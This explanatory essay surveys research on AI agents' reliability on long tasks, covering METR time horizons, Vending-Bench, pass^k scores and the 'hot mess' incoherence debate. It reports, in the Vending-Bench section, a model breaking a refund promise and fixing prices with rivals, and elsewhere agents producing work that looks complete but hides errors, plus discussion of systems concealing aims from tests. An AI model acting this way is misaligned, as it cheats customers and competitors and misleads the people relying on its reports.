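Ord's data came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR finds it as follows:

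1. It pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has produced a usable time, it estimates the length.
2. It runs the agent several times on each task, usually six to eight, and marks each run as a pass or a failure.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

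The curve is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% when (*t*/*h*)^*β* is ¼, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (¼)^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues' curve also has an interpretation that doesn't involve subtasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online essay replying to Ord, treats each task as the agent's opponent in a contest, as in chess ratings. If the agent's strength is *h* and the task's is *t*, the agent wins with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with *β* = 1. On this account, a longer task is simply harder, and the agent doesn't necessarily fail by slipping along the way.

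A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and that the test tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed were new to the project, so they needed longer than an employee who knows it well. METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately. But much of an office manager's month consists of such separate jobs, and *p*ⁿ applies whenever all of them have to go right.

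### Why the measured curves are flatter

In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, close enough to Ord's 0.32 given the noise in the data. The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Alexander Barry's analysis, which METR (2026) published in March, gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth as long. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

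Barry tried several other ways of analysing the same results.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Same, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| One slope for all models, adjusted for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |
| Standard curve, if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about 0.22 |

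The last row shows that a few failures on very easy tasks have a large effect. METR chooses the curve that gives the observed results the highest probability, and scores the fit by the logarithm of that probability. A failure with a one-in-ten chance under the curve lowers the score by 2.3 points, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers it by 6.9. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The hypothetical model in the last row is strictly better than the real Opus 4.6, but its measured 50% horizon is three hours shorter.

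Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's unaided estimates are within a factor of four. If some tasks labelled as 15 minutes really take an hour, agents will appear to fail short tasks. If some labelled as ten hours really take four, agents will appear to succeed at long ones. Correcting for this involves a lot of guesswork, and Barry warns against relying on the adjusted figures.

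Even with these corrections, the ratio stays below 0.32. The most likely further reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In an example from METR's explanation of its method, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

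This variety flattens the curve even if each task has a constant hazard. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are difficult, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its overall success rate is 80% on tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% on tasks of about three hours, so the 80% length is 0.22 times the 50% length. Most of its failures on short tasks are on difficult ones. At 12 hours it still succeeds on 30% of tasks, nearly all of them easy, whereas a single half-life of three hours would give 6%.

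### What too few long tasks do to the estimate

METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None takes more than 30 hours. The set therefore has few tasks that an agent with a horizon near 12 hours would be expected to fail, so the estimate of that horizon depends largely on the shape assumed for the curve.

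A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When Barry left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine. A few tasks can also lower the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

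The result for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next and stronger model, provides almost no test of Ord's prediction. METR added the model to its chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A ratio with such a measurement as its denominator is unreliable too. The version METR tested was also an early one, which Barry describes as notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

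The two horizons are not independent measurements either. METR (2026), a list of limitations by one of the method's developers, notes that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at the hardest tasks can appear to get worse at easy ones. It adds that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under the constant-hazard model and about 19 seconds under METR's curve. That range is too wide to help an owner decide what to delegate without checking.

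### Whether the danger falls or rises during a task

Ord abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026 after reading a new analysis of METR's data. Fergus Hamilton (2026) thought it implausible that a two-day task was just a longer version of a two-hour one, and fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *κ* = 1, falls as the task goes on if *κ* is smaller, and rises if it is larger. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.32^(1/*κ*), which is 0.15 at *κ* = 0.6 and 0.28 at *κ* = 0.9. Ord concluded that agents do better than his model had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

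A falling hazard within each task would help anyone hoping to use AI for long projects, because an agent that had got through the first day would be more likely to get through the second. But the mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling curve of the kind Hamilton fitted can occur whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises. METR measures each task at only one length, so even a perfectly precise curve couldn't show which of these is happening.

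Repeated runs of the same task supply some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, completing a two-hour task twice in two tries is exactly as likely as completing a similar four-hour task in one try. If the hazard falls during a task, completing the four-hour task is more likely, because its second half is safer than a fresh start. If the hazard rises, both short runs succeeding is more likely. This comparison works even when some tasks are much harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is similar at each length.

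Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which agents pass four runs out of four half the time. If the hazard were constant, this length would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the hazard rises. But runs that METR launches together might come out alike because they share a fault, so Zhao also compared runs launched at different times. These comparisons suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, and for three of the five models with enough runs in the newer data.

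These results depend on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao keeps only tasks that people were timed doing. Zhao is also the sole author and used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, but reports having personally checked the proofs and results. The finding that METR's curves do not show the hazard falling as a task goes on is more secure. If the hazard does rise, the reason could be that errors accumulate during a task, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that follows the same task at several lengths.

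### Correcting mistakes and repeating them

The formula *p*ⁿ treats every mistake as final, but an agent that notices an error can often undo it. Suppose the office manager makes a mistake on 1% of steps and catches nine in ten before they do any damage. Its reliability per step then rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to newer models adapting better to their mistakes.

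An agent may also make more mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. A language model continues the text in front of it, and in a long task that text increasingly consists of its own output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy fell over the run, although the turns did not get harder.

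To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues gave models artificial histories of the same length but with different numbers of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the model did on the next turn, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were still prone to it, but models trained to reason before answering largely were not, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

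Self-conditioning makes the steps depend on one another, so it is a different problem from a high error rate. Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step of a 1,000-step task starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps, reaching 1% for the last 100. The chance of a perfect run is then about 0.4%, compared with 37% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. Someone who tested only the first 100 steps would see a 90% success rate and have no warning that the error rate rises later.

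The good performance of reasoning models is evidence that this barrier is not permanent. But adding numbers has a clear right answer at each turn. An agent that misunderstands what its employer wants may reason carefully at every step and still base every decision on that misunderstanding.

### Vending-Bench

Before it opened a real shop, Andon Labs studied long tasks in a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each agent a vending machine and $500, and it had to pay a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Its working memory held only a small part of the record, so it could also keep notes. None of these tasks is difficult on its own, but each run could last for 2,000 messages and used tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

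Each of the main models attempted the task five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who attempted the task once. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about $907, and its worst run ended with $369. An owner who saw one of Sonnet's bad runs would not have hired it, despite its high average.

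The collapses often started with a trivial error. An agent would act as if an order had arrived on the promised day, try to stock the machine too early, and get an error. An employee would have checked the storeroom, but some agents went into loops or lost track of the business. In one run, Sonnet treated the business as closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In the terms used for early attempts at general AI, an agent that loops has crashed, while one that keeps writing letters about an imaginary crime is unstable.

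Backlund and Petersson found little relation between when a run collapsed and when the agent's memory filled up, which is evidence against limited memory as the cause. They describe small errors that led to larger ones, which resembles self-conditioning, but they did not test for it with artificial histories. Five runs per model are also too few to estimate reliably how often collapses occur.

Later models were much steadier. Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,478, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,018. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, so the models could still have managed the business much better. Opus 4.6 was reliable enough to pursue profit for the whole year, and the most striking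 faults in its runs were methods that a decent owner would not want, rather than breakdowns. It promised a refund and decided not to send it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with its rivals to fix prices.

### Passing once and passing every time

Vending-Bench shows wide variation between runs of the same job. A Princeton University team that includes Rabanser and Kapoor has measured such variation more systematically. It maintains a public evaluation of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that require research and tools, and on the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

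The same agent can look excellent or unreliable depending on how it is scored. Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, while pass^*k* requires success on all of them. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of rebooking a particular passenger correctly on each attempt, it has a 99.8% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of doing so all five times. Pass@*k* is a reasonable measure of what the agent can do, but pass^*k* is closer to what an airline would need.

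According to the team's *Key Findings*, the gap between these scores was substantial for every model. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways, or because a weak model fails every time. Agents handled technical faults well, such as a tool that stopped working, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was worded differently. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

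Two of the team's measures improved noticeably: safety, and how well agents' stated confidence matched their accuracy. The team takes this as a sign that reliability improves when developers aim for it, and suspects that developers have not yet aimed for consistency. If so, the slow progress so far is only weak evidence that consistency is hard to achieve.

### Agents at work on AI research

Benchmarks consist of tasks packaged in advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) instead estimated how often agents completed the company's own researchers' tasks without help.

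| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. In early 2026, METR's curve gave Opus 4.6 even odds of completing 12-hour tasks, but in October OpenAI's agents, with newer models, still completed fewer than half of three-hour tasks. The two figures measure different work, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI also counts only what the agents finished on their own.

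Success fell with length more slowly than it would if the chance of failure were the same in every hour. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a constant chance of failure would make the second success rate the square of the first, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were 13% and 35%. Agents may have corrected some of their errors. Researchers may also have given them longer tasks only where they expected success. According to the news site Infobae (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that choices of this kind could account for part of the improvement since March.

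The average also hides large differences between kinds of work, so length evidently explains only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work which looked complete could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

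When agents did finish longer jobs, people had corrected many of the errors. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Such a system can be very useful, but its success rate doesn't show how often it would succeed alone.

A 2026 experiment withheld that help for much longer. Researchers from the Princeton group and their collaborators took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars to answer them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of poor data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

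The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two cases are a small sample. But the agents had a chance to catch their mistakes. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, although they still had hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use.

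## Whether more capable systems become less coherent

On Vending-Bench, weaker agents lost track of the business they were running, while Claude Opus 4.6 pursued profit consistently, even by fixing prices. If more intelligent systems generally pursue their goals more consistently, incoherence would be temporary and the lasting problem would be misalignment. The opposite prediction is that more intelligent systems behave less consistently, which would make it hard to keep general AI working towards any goal.

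### The coherence argument

The first prediction rests on the cost of inconsistency. Suppose an AI office manager prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a $10 fee to change to one it prefers. Starting with C, it pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C. It has spent $30 and has the supplier it started with. The argument continues as follows:

1. A system with conflicting preferences wastes resources by its own standards.
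2. An intelligent system can notice the waste, which gives it a reason to remove the conflict.
3. A system without such conflicts behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is.
4. Under many utility functions, more money and more control are always useful, so a system whose function differs from what people want will end up competing with them.

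Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes this reasoning as part of the standard case that AI could cause a catastrophe. She accepts that inconsistency puts some pressure on a system to change, but doubts that we know how strong the pressure is or where it leads. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences still run in a circle. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are less common than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

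She also points out that a system can be useful without being anything like a utility maximiser. A robot could reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y". It would not look for new ways to tidy, and unless one of its rules led it to think about improving itself, nothing would push it to become more consistent. Buyers might even prefer such systems if maximisers with slightly wrong goals do serious damage, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

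### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, each becoming "a hotter mess" as it gets smarter. He noted that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting aims and sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, he observed, they did something badly thought out that changed with the wording of the prompt or the random seed, and they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argued that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint on behavior, which should get harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

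He tested the idea with a survey of 14 people he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them wrote lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of these raters had also written a list. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and each rater saw the entities in a random order.

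The instructions defined intelligence as capability, regardless of how effectively the entity used it. The question about coherence had three versions: how well a single fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining mess. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, the entities ranked higher on average for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence. Raters considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence.

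Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and listed many of its weaknesses. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of planning. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of what it does.

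The three phrasings don't quite mean the same thing either, as a reader pointed out in the comments on RobertM (2026), *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Two of them favour anything with one simple goal, such as a thermostat, while the third is about whether the parts of a system work against each other. A large company could do badly on the first two and well on the third. The survey may therefore show only that intelligent entities have more goals.

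Even if more capable systems do become less coherent, they are not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherent share is five times as effective. Jakub, in *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, thinks it would be more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A commenter on those notes adds that AI develops very differently from animals and people, so a trend among living things may not hold for AI.

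### Splitting error into bias and variance

In February 2026 Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, and four colleagues published measurements to replace the opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran the same models many times on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Bias is the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the error that changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

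One can write an answer to a multiple-choice question as a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. A wrong answer then differs from the right one by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Model A gives the same answers on every run. Model B has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random.

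| | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Model B | 70% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 80% |

Model B's average answer gives 0.7 to the right option and 0.1 to each wrong one, so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 of its error is variance. The two models would look equally good on a single run. But taking the most frequent answer over many runs would make Model B right on every question and would not improve Model A.

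The main commercial models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Hägele and colleagues also used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that comes in several sizes. They gave the models four kinds of task:

- GPQA, multiple-choice questions in science at graduate level;
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects;
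- SWE-bench, the set of real software faults that the Darwin Gödel Machine also worked on;
- questions about a model's own attitudes, for example to being disconnected or having its goals changed.

They did this work in the summer of 2025, so the results describe models well behind those that companies released in 2026.

### Longer reasoning

For every model and task, variance made up a larger share of the model's error as it reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

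Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers divided a model's 30 attempts at each GPQA question into shorter and longer halves. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but much more incoherent. The same was true on SWE-bench when they divided the attempts by number of actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, although the researchers chose it because it was among the most variable.

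Raising the limit on how much a model can reason before it answers, by contrast, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced incoherence for every model but Sonnet 4. Answers were most scattered when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question. The model may have reasoned for longer because it was lost, not because it was allowed more time, as can happen to a person working on a familiar kind of problem.

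*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning can justify only one or two of the options, while a longer chain can justify more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers from any model because of how the questions are built. The data fit this explanation and the researchers' own equally well.

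### Harder questions

GPQA's own difficulty labels poorly predicted how long models reasoned. But models from different companies tended to reason at length about the same questions, and to get more of those wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty, and found that models were most incoherent on the questions that were hardest by this measure. The study therefore can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and length.

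A commenter on RobertM's critique thought the result trivial because everybody makes more random mistakes on harder tasks, but more random mistakes do not necessarily raise incoherence. If Model B's accuracy fell from 70% to 40% and its wrong answers remained random, its incoherence would fall from 80% to 60%, because its average answer would be further from the right one. Something else must raise incoherence on hard questions. One possibility is that the few errors a good model makes on easy questions are mostly fixed misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key, both of which this method counts as bias.

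### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest group of questions, they were more incoherent, because their bias had fallen faster than their variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.60 and a variance of 0.40 on hard questions, and a larger one has 0.15 and 0.20. The larger model has about a third of the total error, but its incoherence is 57% instead of 40%.

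Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on MMLU. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did. This broadly fits the Princeton team's finding that larger models were not reliably more consistent as agents.

RobertM objects that the paper's summary emphasised cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. In Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's authors replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But those two were the 2023 survey and an experiment with very small networks.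 The mixed results came from language models, which are the best evidence of the three about the AI people use.

### Training networks to imitate an optimiser

The experiment with small networks addressed a narrower question: as a model grows, does it learn the right target faster than it learns to pursue that target reliably? Hägele and colleagues used a function with a single lowest point *b*:

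*f*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

Here *x* is a position in four dimensions, and the matrix *A* gives the function the shape of a stretched bowl, about 50 times as curved in one direction as in another. The experiment had four steps:

1. An ordinary optimisation program produced 20,000 paths down the sides of the bowl, each made of 4,096 short steps.
2. The researchers trained networks of different sizes, from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step from the current position.
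3. They started each network from 4,096 places and let it follow its own predictions for 2,048 steps.
4. They compared the end points with the lowest point of the bowl, and divided the error into bias and variance.

Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but their bias fell much faster, so their incoherence rose. Incoherence also rose with the number of steps for networks of every size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over a long series of actions.

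The scatter here differs in kind from the scatter on GPQA. The networks always chose their most likely prediction, so a given starting point always led to the same path, and the variation came from the different starting points. RobertM's more basic objection is that the smallest networks missed the target because they were too weak to follow the path, not because they were optimizing for a different target, so their bias had nothing to do with misalignment.

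Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next, and only a tiny fraction of dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. Like other counting arguments, this one doesn't show that training will fail to find the rare systems. RobertM quotes a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training finds them anyway. One of the authors agreed, and said the point was that almost any useful property takes hard work to produce. The exchange doesn't settle whether training makes a system good at pursuing goals before giving it the right goal.

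### Whether the score is about goals

The difference between bias and misalignment also matters for the tests on language models. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has probably learned something false, and nobody would infer from the error that it has a goal. Bias on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is misaligned, and variance is weak evidence that it isn't.

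The score also depends on which outcome we measure. Suppose a misaligned AI office manager diverts a little money every month, each time from a different account. Its behaviour looks incoherent if we measure which account it takes from, but is consistent if we measure whether money goes missing. A reader of RobertM's critique made a related point about games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to choose moves at random.

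RobertM adds that the paper's scheme barely accounts for a system that deliberately hides its aims. A co-author replied that such a system would fit the scheme well, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want, which is bias. But the test would measure that bias only if it included a situation in which the system acts on its hidden aim. Otherwise the system would give its best answers throughout and make only ordinary mistakes, so its score would resemble a harmless system's. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

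Part of the dispute was about the word "incoherence". RobertM notes that by the paper's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model whose rare errors are random is almost totally incoherent. Another reader thought the paper had repeated the naming mistake that McDermott criticised in 1976. The researchers accepted some of this, changed the term to "error incoherence" and revised their blog post. One of them said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

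A system can complete far more long tasks than its predecessor even if a larger share of its remaining failures is random. Some readers also objected that models could not possibly be getting less coherent while companies were training them to do longer and longer tasks. They were treating how often a system fails as evidence of how it fails.

### Averaging and other remedies

If errors are random, averaging several runs should remove many of them. Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on GPQA by collecting 320 answers to each question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For Model B, averaging ten runs would reduce variance from 0.48 to 0.048, total error from 0.60 to about 0.17, and incoherence from 80% to 29%.

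They doubt that this would help much with agents, because many actions are irreversible. An office manager can't pay a bill ten times and take the average, but it could decide ten times whether to pay and then act once. That would take much more computation, but it might be worth it for large payments. It would work less well if all ten decisions relied on the same false belief from earlier in the month.

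Which remedy would work depends on what causes the scatter. According to *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a single score combines failures that need different treatment:

- An agent loses track of information it had earlier, as Luna did with its attendance policy. Repeating the information just before the decision should fix this.
- An agent never looks for information that it needed and could easily have found. Giving it an explicit way to ask before it takes a risky step should help.
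- An agent has all the relevant information and still makes a harmful choice. Neither of the other remedies would change that, so it would need different training.

The essay argues that the first kind probably accounts for most of the incoherence in the data, because it is the kind that should get worse as tasks get longer. It proposes testing this by running the first two remedies on the recorded failures, but does not carry out the experiment.

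### What incoherence leaves open about instability

This research compared separate attempts at the same task, so it did not measure instability. An office manager that grew more lenient about leave over the month, in the same way on every run, would be unstable, but its errors would count as bias because they would repeat across runs. A manager that applied one leave policy throughout one run and a different policy throughout the next would be incoherent by this measure without being unstable. Measuring instability would require following a system's decisions through a single long run, and one author said the team had not studied whether errors within a run resemble each other.

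The two are still likely to be connected. Variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and runs that end in very different places must have diverged somewhere along the way. The results are therefore some evidence that a general AI built from similar models would behave erratically on long tasks, and that making the models larger would not fix this by itself. They are much weaker evidence about its goals. They do not support the stronger claim that such a system would stop working, since the larger models made fewer errors overall.

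Hägele and colleagues also describe how the trend could reverse. Bias can arise because a model fails to do what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded the wrong thing. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it does not reduce the second. Suppose a badly chosen training objective contributes a constant 0.05 to a system's error, and better models reduce the variance from 0.45 to 0.01. Incoherence would then fall from 90% to 17%, and most of the remaining error would come from the system consistently pursuing what the developers had mistakenly rewarded. The researchers believed their test tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so their experiments could not show how soon the trend would reverse.

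## Failures in training large models and models that were withdrawn

Hägele and colleagues tested finished models. Developers also see failures that few outsiders notice, because they happen during training or the company never releases the model. In a failure of optimisation, the training process stops working. In a failure of capability, training finishes but the model isn't good enough to sell. In a failure of conduct, the model can do the work but does things its developers won't accept. The difference matters for the argument about general AI because developers have repaired some of these failures in hours, while others took months.

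### Loss spikes and restarts

A language model's loss, or prediction error, at each point in a text is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 7 to about 0.09%. Each training step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output:

new weights = old weights − *η* × *g*

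Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in loss, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Normally the loss falls slowly over many thousands of steps, but in a loss spike it suddenly jumps. It may then come down on its own or diverge, meaning that it stays high or keeps climbing until the model is useless.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a model with 175 billion parameters. The team also released the logbook of the run. Many of the interruptions came from hardware failures, which led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones, or nearly two a day on average. Each time, training resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

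Divergence was a separate problem. The team found that the run could recover if they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tightened gradient clipping, a rule that shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *c*:

if ‖*g*‖ > *c*, replace *g* with *g* × *c*/‖*g*‖

A limit of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 30 to a thirtieth of its size. Zhang and colleagues reduced the limit to 0.3, which would shrink the same gradient to a hundredth. Other attempts failed. For example, they switched to a simpler optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights), but progress soon levelled off and they switched back.

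Google had similar trouble that year with PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) reports about 20 spikes in the training loss at irregular intervals, some of them late in training. Each time, the team restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so a spike evidently required a particular combination of data and weights.

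Smaller versions of PaLM had no loss spikes. That supports the idea that large systems can fail in ways that small ones don't, so a small trial run may not reveal the problem. But the repair took little extra training, since going back 100 steps 20 times repeats about 2,000 steps, less than 1% of a run of about 255,000.

By 2025 developers had methods aimed at the causes of training failures, whereas skipping data treats the symptom. One cause is in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another and scores the pair. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, found in a trial run that the highest scores rose above 1,000, which can make training diverge. It was using Muon, an optimiser that helps a model learn more from each token of data than the usual optimiser does, but that made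 this problem more common.

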